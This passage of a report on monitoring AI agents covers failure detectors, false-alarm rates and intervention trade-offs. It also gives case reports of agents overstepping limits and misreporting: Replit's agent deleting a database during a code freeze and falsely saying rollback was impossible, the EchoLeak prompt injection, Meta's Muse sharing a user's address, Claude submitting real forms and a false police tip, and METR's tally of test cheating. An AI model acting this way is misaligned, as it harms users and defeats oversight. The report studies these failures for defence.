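Some failures can be detected without a model of normal behaviour. In one part of the study, agents gathered figures with tools and reported a total. Dubey wrote a check that adds up the figures the agent received and compares the sum with the reported total. A second check tests whether the agent made every tool call the task required. The table compares these checks with the statistical monitor on the same runs.

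| Method | Failures caught | False alarms on healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| Recomputed total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recomputed total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in these runs, which gave the checks an advantage. On 120 later runs, with the checks unchanged, recomputing the total caught 54% of failures and the two checks together caught 93%, with no false alarms on 64 healthy runs. On Llama 3.1, without adjustment, they caught all 110 failures and flagged none of the 10 healthy runs. This is good evidence that fixed checks transfer to a new model much better than the monitor does.

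These checks only work for tasks with an answer that software can recompute. The check on totals resembles the third stage of Kaynar and colleagues' answer check and, like it, can fail to detect missing rows.

Another check compares each tool result with the formats the tool can produce. It raised no false alarms on 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of runs with corrupted context. Of its 218 alarms, 215 came within one step of the fault, so software could often stop the agent before it used the bad data.

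### Whether acting on an alarm helps

Dubey then tried to repair 55 runs that had ended with a wrong answer and that the checks had flagged. Software returned each run to the last step where the agent gathered facts, and the agent continued from there. A second attempt would fix some wrong answers anyway, so the comparison is with a plain retry.

| What the agent received | Runs repaired |
|---|---|
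| Nothing (plain retry) | 16% |
| The name of the check that failed | 45% |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The detailed finding, with values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

Across all 120 runs in the trial, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and took about one extra model call per run. It spoiled no correct answers because the checks had not flagged any. This was the only improvement that remained statistically significant after correcting for testing several methods. Giving the agent more information didn't help, even though about half of the detailed findings contained the correct total.

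Alarms from the behavioural monitor were less useful for repair. In a small live test with five runs per type of failure, retrying fixed four of the five goal drift runs. It couldn't fix a broken tool, which would return the same bad result again. When the agent was stuck in a loop, the benefit was that the run ended after 10 steps instead of 30.

An alarm that interrupts healthy runs can do more harm than good. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict when an agent would fail. When it predicted failure, they undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The predictor had an excellent AUROC of 0.94, yet on a set of factual questions, the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64% to 38.5% or less, depending on the method.

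To explain this, let *p* be the share of runs that would fail without intervention, *r* the share of those that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. The success rate changes by *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*, so intervention helps only if

*p* > *d* ÷ (*r* + *d*)

In a simulation of household tasks, a pilot with one model gave *r* = 12% and *d* = 56%, so intervention would help only if more than about 82% of runs failed. About 89% failed, and in the full test intervention raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points. In Dubey's repair trial, *d* was zero, so any rescue was a gain. Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating *r*, *d* and the failure rate with a pilot of 50 tasks, run with and without intervention, which is large enough to detect a large loss but too small to measure a slight one.

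### How much warning there is

A correct alarm is useless if the run ends first. To see how much time monitors have, Dubey used a dataset from *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) that marks the decisive error in each failed run, meaning the earliest step at which a correction would have turned failure into success. In some runs, the researchers inserted the error. In the others, a language model proposed which step was decisive and repeated checks by the same model had to confirm it, so some of these labels may be off by a step or two.

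Of 771 failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the decisive error, and only 7% continued for at least nine steps after it. The monitor relies on a running total that needs several steps to grow, so it caught about half of the failures with nine or more steps left and none of those with three or fewer. Overall, it caught 4.8% of failures with false alarms limited to 5%, about as many as random alarms would catch. These runs averaged only 11.5 turns, and a monitor has more time to catch an error when an agent works for hours.

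Having a model read each step can give a faster warning than measuring behaviour, but it requires a model call for each step. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model that identified the exact step of the error in 59.5% of failed runs and raised false alarms on 2.4% of healthy ones. A much larger general model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found the step almost as often (54.0%) but raised false alarms on 43.2% of healthy runs. The small model had trained on similar runs, so a company's own agent would be a harder test.

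A model's internal activations may make it possible to predict failure even earlier. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that scores based on behaviour were barely better than chance after an agent's first round and became useful only around the third or fourth, when over a third of runs had already finished. Simple classifiers using the activations could predict failure from the first round. The agents were small open models in a crafting game and a simulated shop. A company that buys access to a commercial model usually can't see its activations.

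An alarm can also come too early to be informative. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran et al., 2026) tested monitors on simulated coding runs in which the agent eventually did something harmful, such as leaking data. A set of 847 text patterns flagged 86% of these runs, but only 23% of those alarms came at the first harmful step or within three steps after it, compared with 24% for alarms at random times. On average, the patterns matched five steps before the first harmful step, and they also flagged 78% of clean runs. An alarm that went off whenever the purchasing assistant opened the supplier database would have the same flaw, because it would precede every payment, whether correct or not.

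A language model that judged each step did far better in that test. It flagged 95% of the harmful runs and 5.6% of the clean ones, and 89% of its alarms fell within the window.

Monitor designers also choose how far ahead to predict. Huang and colleagues trained monitors to estimate the chance of failure within a set number of steps. With a target of 10% false alarms, the monitors caught between 56% and 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark. Longer horizons gave earlier warnings but caught fewer failures on some benchmarks, because early steps contain weaker evidence of what will happen much later.

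### Estimating the chance of a violation

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tried to predict harm from combinations of steps that look safe individually, such as reading a customer file and then sending an email. Their system records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules assign this record one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

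The system then models the run as a *Markov chain*, in which the chance of moving to each level depends only on the current level. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated these chances from 285 runs by an agent based on Claude Sonnet.

| Current level | Stays | Moves to a higher level short of violation | Moves to violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| Mild | 74% | 13% | 13% |
| Elevated | 81% | 12% | 7% |
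| Critical | 93% | none left | 7% |

A run at the mild level has about a 24% chance of reaching a violation within two steps. This is the sum of three routes. The run can reach a violation directly (13%), stay mild for one step and then reach one (0.74 × 0.13, or 9.6%), or become elevated and then reach one (0.13 × 0.07, or 0.9%). Within five steps, the chance is 46%. The monitor raises an alarm when this chance passes a threshold.

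The averages combine tasks with very different violation rates. All communication runs and 80% of data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with only 3% to 4% of system administration and debugging runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore built a separate chain for each category. On 72 test runs, their monitor caught 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, with false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6%, with a false-alarm rate of 38.2%.

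The trial is good evidence that some kinds of task are much riskier than others, but weak evidence that the monitor can tell a safe email run from an unsafe one. The test runs were chosen to have roughly the same mix of categories and violations as the whole set. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, without looking at anything the agent did, would therefore catch about 36 of the 38 violations and wrongly flag about 4 of the 34 safe runs, which matches the monitor's own rates of 94.7% and 11.8%.

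The definition of a violation adds to the doubt. The rules can't check what an email contains, so an agent that removed the private data before sending could still count as a violator. A monitor like this might flag nearly every run of the purchasing assistant, which has to read supplier records and then make payments.

The chain also implies that any agent that runs forever will eventually commit a violation, because in the model risk can build up but hardly ever falls. Real agents finish their tasks, in this case after 2 to 25 steps.

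### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the purchasing assistant carries out 10,000 runs and 100 of them (1%) fail. A monitor with the rates that Dubey measured would catch 54 of the failures and raise false alarms on 17% of the 9,900 healthy runs, which is 1,683. Only 54 of the 1,737 alarms, or about 3%, would be real.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same argument about software that detects intruders in computer networks. When the event is rare, the false-alarm rate limits the system's usefulness more than the detection rate does. Here, even if the detector caught every event, the same 17% false-alarm rate would make about 94% of its alarms false.

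Tests often hide the problem of false alarms because so many of the test runs fail. If half of the runs failed, about three quarters of the same monitor's alarms would be real. Felicia and colleagues calculate that 60% of their language-model judge's alarms would be real if 8.1% of runs were harmful. If only 1% of runs were harmful, about 15% of its alarms would be real.

The fixed check raised no false alarms on 63 healthy runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4.8%, with 95% confidence. When an event doesn't occur in *n* trials, the upper limit on its rate at that confidence level is about 3 ÷ *n*. If the true rate were 4.8%, 63 runs in a row without a false alarm would happen only about 5% of the time.

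| Method | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical monitor | 54 | 1,683 | 3% |
| Recomputed total, if it never raises a false alarm | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| Recomputed total, at the upper limit of 4.8% | 60 | About 470 | 11% |

Including the 64 healthy runs from the later test lowers the limit to 2.4%, or about 230 false alarms in 9,900 runs. The check on the format of tool results raised no false alarms in 1,825 runs, so its limit is about 0.16%, or about 16 false alarms in 9,900 runs.

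### Setting thresholds in the register

The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) gives two settings for a monitor that measures how often a coding agent repeats the same steps. The strict setting would suit an automatic reset because it raised no false alarms, though it caught only 11.3% of failures. The looser setting caught 85.2% of failures, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct, so the paper recommends it for alerting a person. But most of the runs seem to have failed, and at a similar setting the alarms were correct only 1.02 times as often as an alarm on every run would have been.

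Reviewing every alarm can be worth the money even when few alarms are real. If a review costs $5 and a wrong payment costs $1,000, reviewing all 1,737 alarms costs about $8,700 and could prevent up to $54,000 in losses. This assumes that the alarm comes before the payment and that the reviewer recognises the problem. The tests of approval prompts suggest that a reviewer may miss a real problem after dozens of false alarms in a row. The company should therefore limit the number of alarms per reviewer per day, and raise the threshold or restrict the alarm to riskier actions when that limit is exceeded.

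The company could also send the alarms to a second check. If Dubey's judge examined all 1,737 alarms and its errors were unrelated to the monitor's, it would confirm about 30 real failures and 88 false alarms. A quarter of the confirmed alarms would be real, instead of 3%. But the company would catch only 30 of the 100 failures, and possibly fewer, because the judge and the monitor tend to miss different ones.

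Automatic interruption calls for a stricter standard. Suppose the monitor catches 54 of the 100 failing runs and a retry repairs 45% of those, or about 24 runs. The monitor also interrupts 1,683 healthy runs. If more than about one in 70 of these interruptions ruined the run, the company would be better off without the monitor.

For each alarm, the register should record the number of healthy runs in the test, the number of false alarms and the resulting upper limit on the false-alarm rate. Ruan and colleagues calculate that a test needs about 299 successful runs, with none stopped, to show with 95% confidence that a monitor lets at least 99% of such runs continue. For 98%, it needs 149. For the purchasing assistant, these runs should come from the company's own agent and include its rare but legitimate tasks, such as year-end refunds.

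If most failures end within three steps, an employee who answers an alert ten minutes later will be too late to stop a payment unless the software has held it.

| Alarm | Action for the purchasing assistant | Condition for using it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment doesn't match the approved invoice | Hold the payment | About 300 healthy runs without a false alarm |
| Tool result has an impossible format | Stop before the agent uses the result, and report the tool | A new test whenever the tool changes |
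| Accumulated surprise passes the threshold | Log it, and run a stronger check before the next payment | A baseline from the current model and tools |
| Estimated chance of a violation is high | Require approval for outgoing data | Better results than flagging the whole task category |

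## Case reports: what was visible before the harm

Researchers who insert a fault into a run know when the failure began, but after a real incident someone has to reconstruct this from logs, screenshots and company statements. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented publicly well enough to place them in the register and to ask what the earliest sign was, how long it took anyone to act, and which control was missing.

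### A deleted database and a false statement about recovery

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was experimenting with Replit's coding agent, which builds and runs software from a user's descriptions. The agent deleted his live database even though he had ordered a code freeze, a ban on changes. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them.

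The deletion belongs in the row on excessive agency because the agent's credentials allowed it to delete everything, even though Lemkin had authorised no changes. The earliest recorded sign is a change the agent made without showing him, which may have been the deletion itself. If so, there was no lead time: an alert would have reached Lemkin after the data was gone, and only software that held the command before it ran could have prevented the loss.

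In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent then told him it was impossible to roll the database back to an earlier version, but the rollback worked. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Either way, the statement was a hallucination, and it could have done more lasting damage than the deletion, because a user who believed it might have given up on recoverable data. The grounding check here is to test the restore function before accepting that it doesn't work.

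The Stack called the affair a storm in a teacup and said Lemkin had blithely accepted the agent's statement. He could have checked it sooner, but a company that sells an agent to people who don't write code can't rely on them to know when the agent is wrong about a database.

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of the cause. Tom's Hardware quotes it as writing that it "panicked instead of thinking", and reports that it scored the catastrophe 95 out of 100. The agent made these statements in response to Lemkin's questions afterwards, so they aren't a log of what led to the command. The agent was also wrong about the rollback.

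Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on 20 July, two days after Lemkin's posts, that Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones. NDTV reports that he also promised a refund, an investigation and a planning mode in which the agent can't touch the code. Separating the databases is a much stronger control than giving the agent another instruction, because the agent then can't delete live data while it is developing software.

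Backups need the same separation. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, has an entry from September 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Code reportedly deleted about 48,000 live project files during a repair, along with the version history a developer would normally use to restore them.

### EchoLeak: a flaw that researchers found first

Microsoft 365 Copilot can read a user's email and files to answer questions. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could send a user one email that made Copilot pass internal data to an outside server when the user later asked it a question. The user didn't have to click on anything. The researchers named this prompt injection EchoLeak.

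Reddy and Gujral (2025) call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection taking data out of an AI product in commercial use, but they report no evidence that attackers used it. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had dealt with the flaw before it affected customers. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that such a leak was possible, but not that one happened.

A victim would have had almost no chance of noticing the leak, which Reddy and Gujral compare to an image that fails to load. The trajectory contained two better signs. Copilot had brought an outsider's email into an answer about internal files, and the answer contained a web address from that email. The second sign is the same as in the Northfield example, where the attacker's bank account first appears in untrusted content. Microsoft's existing filter for suspicious text missed the email.

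The repair was slow. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft had a fix ready in April but found further flaws in May. It finished the repair that month, and the public learned of the flaw on 11 June. A company using Copilot before then couldn't have listed this flaw in its register because it didn't know about it, but it could have listed the general scenario and limited what Copilot could read.

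Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside content apart from internal documents and basing access on where content came from. They note that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external messages out of some of Copilot's answers. Excluding those messages makes the assistant less useful, since many questions about a project depend on what customers and suppliers have written. Reddy and Gujral also classify Copilot's retrieval of the outsider's email, one step of the attack, as excessive agency. A company that recorded EchoLeak only under prompt injection might overlook the need to limit what Copilot retrieves.

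### Ten sessions with a file of passwords

In November 2026, the security company NordLayer described an AI coding assistant that had exposed a company's passwords for three weeks. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* recounts that an engineer there had asked the assistant to review proposed software changes. To do this, the assistant needed an access token, a kind of password for software, and the project's instructions pointed it to a file containing one. The same file held production passwords and credentials for other systems, including one used by human resources.

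The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions and sent the contents to an outside AI service each time. It probably did nothing unusual to send them, because every tool result goes to the model. If another company runs the model, reading a secret also discloses it to that company. A rule that checked only emails and uploads would have missed these disclosures.

The task required one token, but the assistant had access to every credential in the file, so this was excessive agency. The earliest sign appeared in the first session, when the assistant opened the file, which contained credentials it didn't need. An alarm then would have been too late to stop the first disclosure but could have prevented the other nine. Later, when the assistant came across a copy of the project without the file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords.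 This wider search was a second, stronger warning because nothing in the request called for it.

The assistant eventually wrote that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them. TechRadar doesn't report when anyone did so, or whether anyone misused the passwords. Storing the token by itself would have been the simplest preventive measure. NordLayer also recommends secure vaults and monitoring what agents access. It sells security products, so it has an interest in both the advice and the story, although separating credentials doesn't require buying anything.

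Approving a command can also expose secrets. According to a November entry in the AI Incident Database, Claude Code reportedly stored credentials inside commands that users had approved for reuse. When developers published their settings files, they published the credentials too. Researchers reportedly found 31,088 distinct secrets in public projects, of which 5,343 still worked. An employee who approves a command may check what it does without considering where the software will save it.

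### A stranger at the door

Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's personal agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings in late September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Muse accepted an offer for a keyboard and gave the buyer Robb's home address without Robb's knowledge.

Screenshots give a detailed timeline. Business Today's *Meta Muse AI allegedly shared user’s address, finalised a sale deal* reports that the buyer planned to come between 8 and 10 p.m. and arrived at about 9:15. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* adds that he received an automated message at 9:27 reading "Yep, I'm here!" Nobody came down, and he left at 9:38. Muse apologised to the buyer in Robb's name and only then told Robb what had happened.

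Robb first objected that he had never approved any of this. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* reports that, after going through the records with Meta, he added that he had chosen "Allow Always" when Muse asked to send messages to buyers, and that the message template included a pickup address he had entered himself. He had still expected Muse to ask before accepting an offer. Meta found no breach of its privacy settings, but Robb says it promised to explain the permission more clearly.

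Robb did give Muse permission to send messages. But accepting an offer on Marketplace takes only a message, so that permission also covered a decision he thought he had kept for himself. This is excessive agency in the form of too much autonomy. Muse would have been safer if it had asked again before sending any message that agreed to a price, gave out the address or fixed a time. Software could easily recognise the address because Robb had typed it in. Recognising that a message accepts an offer is harder and would sometimes require a model's judgement.

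The earliest sign was the message agreeing to the pickup, which Muse sent before the buyer set out. A notification at that point would have let Robb cancel. Even a notification at 9:15 would have left him 23 minutes to reply to the buyer himself.

The message at 9:27 belongs in the hallucination row because Muse had no evidence that Robb was at home. For another item, Muse suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set, a mistake Meta acknowledged. One line of code comparing the offer with the stored minimum could have caught this error, and the permission to send messages doesn't excuse leaving that check out.

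### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on live websites. Most cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, where a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. Two cases, both involving online forms, are especially relevant to the register.

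In one case, researchers gave an unreleased model a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real form instead. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that this happened several times in the same evaluation. The earliest sign was the switch from the practice page to a live address. The model still had to complete the form after that, so a check on the address would have left some time to intervene. A log of plan changes would have shown a reason for the switch, because the practice page was unavailable. But that justified only reporting the problem, since nobody had authorised the model to submit the real form.

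The other case involved the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page described no suspect, and reports Anthropic's view that the model seemed to be producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone.

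The false tip belongs in the hallucination row, and the model's ability to submit it belongs under excessive agency. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but didn't ban submitting forms. Lists of forbidden actions usually miss cases their writers didn't foresee. Software that denied all submissions by default would have blocked the tip even if nobody had thought of a police tip line.

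CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the model submitted the tip at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. They also found that the tip had gone to spam and never reached investigators.

Anthropic describes the real-world impact of its cases as minimal, which seems a fair account of the outcome. But the spam filter that stopped this tip was not one of Anthropic's controls, and another website might have forwarded the tip. A register that rated the risk only by what happened would give it almost the lowest possible score. The rating should also reflect what the tip could have done if it had been forwarded, such as starting an investigation of an innocent person.

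Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. It also built tools to detect and block unsafe actions. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*, the tools blocked every reported case in Anthropic's retests. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Anthropic already knew what the tools had to catch. New cases would be a harder test, as would ordinary web tasks, which would show how often the tools block legitimate actions.

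OpenAI, like Anthropic, noticed warning signs too late. Its agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company conceded that early signs in the weeks before could have triggered an earlier response, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

### The signs and delays together

| Case | Register row | Earliest sign on record | Time until someone acted | Missing control |
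|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Excessive agency, then hallucination | A change the agent did not show the user | Two days from the user's posts to the company's announced fix | Separate development and live databases |
| EchoLeak, January to June 2025 | Prompt injection | An outsider's email used in an answer about internal files | About four months from the report to the fix | Access rules based on the source of content |
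| Password file, reported November 2026 | Excessive agency | The assistant opens a file with credentials it doesn't need | At least three weeks | Separate storage for the one token it needs |
| Muse, September 2026 | Excessive agency, then hallucination | A message agreeing to a pickup | The owner learned after the buyer had left | Approval before accepting an offer or sharing an address |
| False police tip, July 2026 | Hallucination and excessive agency | The submission itself | 72 days to discovery, 81 to telling the police | Denial of form submissions by default |

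Most of these signs were actions in a log rather than odd wording, which supports checking tool calls. The missing controls are mostly ordinary software engineering, and several would have worked without anyone detecting a failure. A faster alarm would have helped only Anthropic, which had a record of the false tip but didn't find it for ten weeks. Microsoft knew about EchoLeak but needed months to repair it.

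None of the five cases is a clear example of goal drift, perhaps because drift seldom looks like an incident.

### How often the same sign means nothing

No alarm stopped any of these agents, but this doesn't show that alarms fail, because case reports mostly exclude successful defences, as does OWASP's incident count. If a monitor had blocked the deletion of Lemkin's database, he would have had little reason to post about it.

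Case reports also leave out the runs in which the same sign appeared but no harm followed. Coding assistants open configuration files all the time, and most of these files may contain nothing secret. To tell whether opening one is a useful warning sign, the company would have to count how often its assistants do so without exposing anything, which it can't learn from the NordLayer case.

Anthropic came closer to such a count when it searched its records for a different kind of incident, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million, and a further review by Claude found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.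 That is one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. The scan was deliberately broad, and nobody would use internet access alone as an alarm. But someone who read only the four case reports would find internet access in all of them and might think it a strong warning sign.

According to the same report, an earlier scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January 2026, only after it came across those runs in August.

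### What hindsight adds

When Robb pressed "Allow Always", he was trying out an agent meant to save him from answering buyers, and approving each message separately would have defeated that purpose. The choice looks careless after a stranger has turned up at the door, because people tend to see a step as an obvious mistake once they know what it led to. Someone who has already clicked through dozens of prompts may be even less likely to think about what a permanent permission covers.

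Hindsight also makes the missing control look easier to choose than it was. A ban on submitting forms became the obvious rule only after the false tip. The people who wrote the instructions had thousands of possible harms to consider, and they did ban several that seemed more serious. A company can reduce this bias by writing down its signals and thresholds before an incident, then checking afterwards whether they would have raised an alarm. If it writes them after the incident, it needs to test them on other runs.

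Public accounts can also be wrong about simple facts. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an international incident monitor with AI-generated text, refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered the data. In the Muse case, Business Today gives the keyboard's listed price as $15, but Mint reports that the agent accepted $600 for it. Loss estimates based on such accounts could be off by a factor of 40 for the keyboard and could count the recovered database as destroyed.

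### How METR collected 44 incidents

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had collected 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* by May 2026. The collection includes only cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, so it leaves out much of the register. EchoLeak wouldn't qualify, because it was a security flaw that researchers demonstrated, and Muse might not, because Robb had given it permission to send messages.

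The 44 incidents came from these sources:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

Anthropic's system cards supply almost half of the collection and seven times as many incidents as OpenAI's post. METR could include only cases that a company had described in enough detail, so a developer that publishes more will seem to have more incidents even if its agents misbehave no more often. A company that used these counts to choose a supplier would penalise developers for being open.

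METR also included only some of the more than 100 solutions in which it had found models cheating on its tests, choosing those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. This is a sensible way to find out what agents can do, but the 18 cases can't show how common or how serious cheating usually is.

METR rates each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). It found elements of both in 25 of the 44 incidents. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 assigned the detailed scores, although seven of the incidents come from its own system card. METR publishes its grading instructions and the individual scores so others can check them.

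None of the agents in the collection effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases if companies had applied it. This is useful to a company that keeps logs but never reads them. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the collection, so the absence of such cases is only weak evidence that they don't occur. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

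Companies have good and bad reasons for leaving out details. Anthropic withheld the names of most organisations in its October report because they had asked it to and because naming them could have exposed weaknesses in their systems. When details are missing, readers have to rely on less direct accounts. For example, UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* relays a New York Times report, based on anonymous sources, that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

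The companies that took part in METR's wider risk report could also decide which of their non-public evidence was disclosed, though Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's statement that the companies had no editorial control. This arrangement gives outsiders access they wouldn't otherwise have, but it also lets a company keep its most embarrassing evidence private.

METR now wants companies to track incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants independent researchers to lead or review those investigations, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Such investigations would help most with questions that can't be settled from screenshots, such as why Muse treated the pickup as something it could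 arrange without asking.
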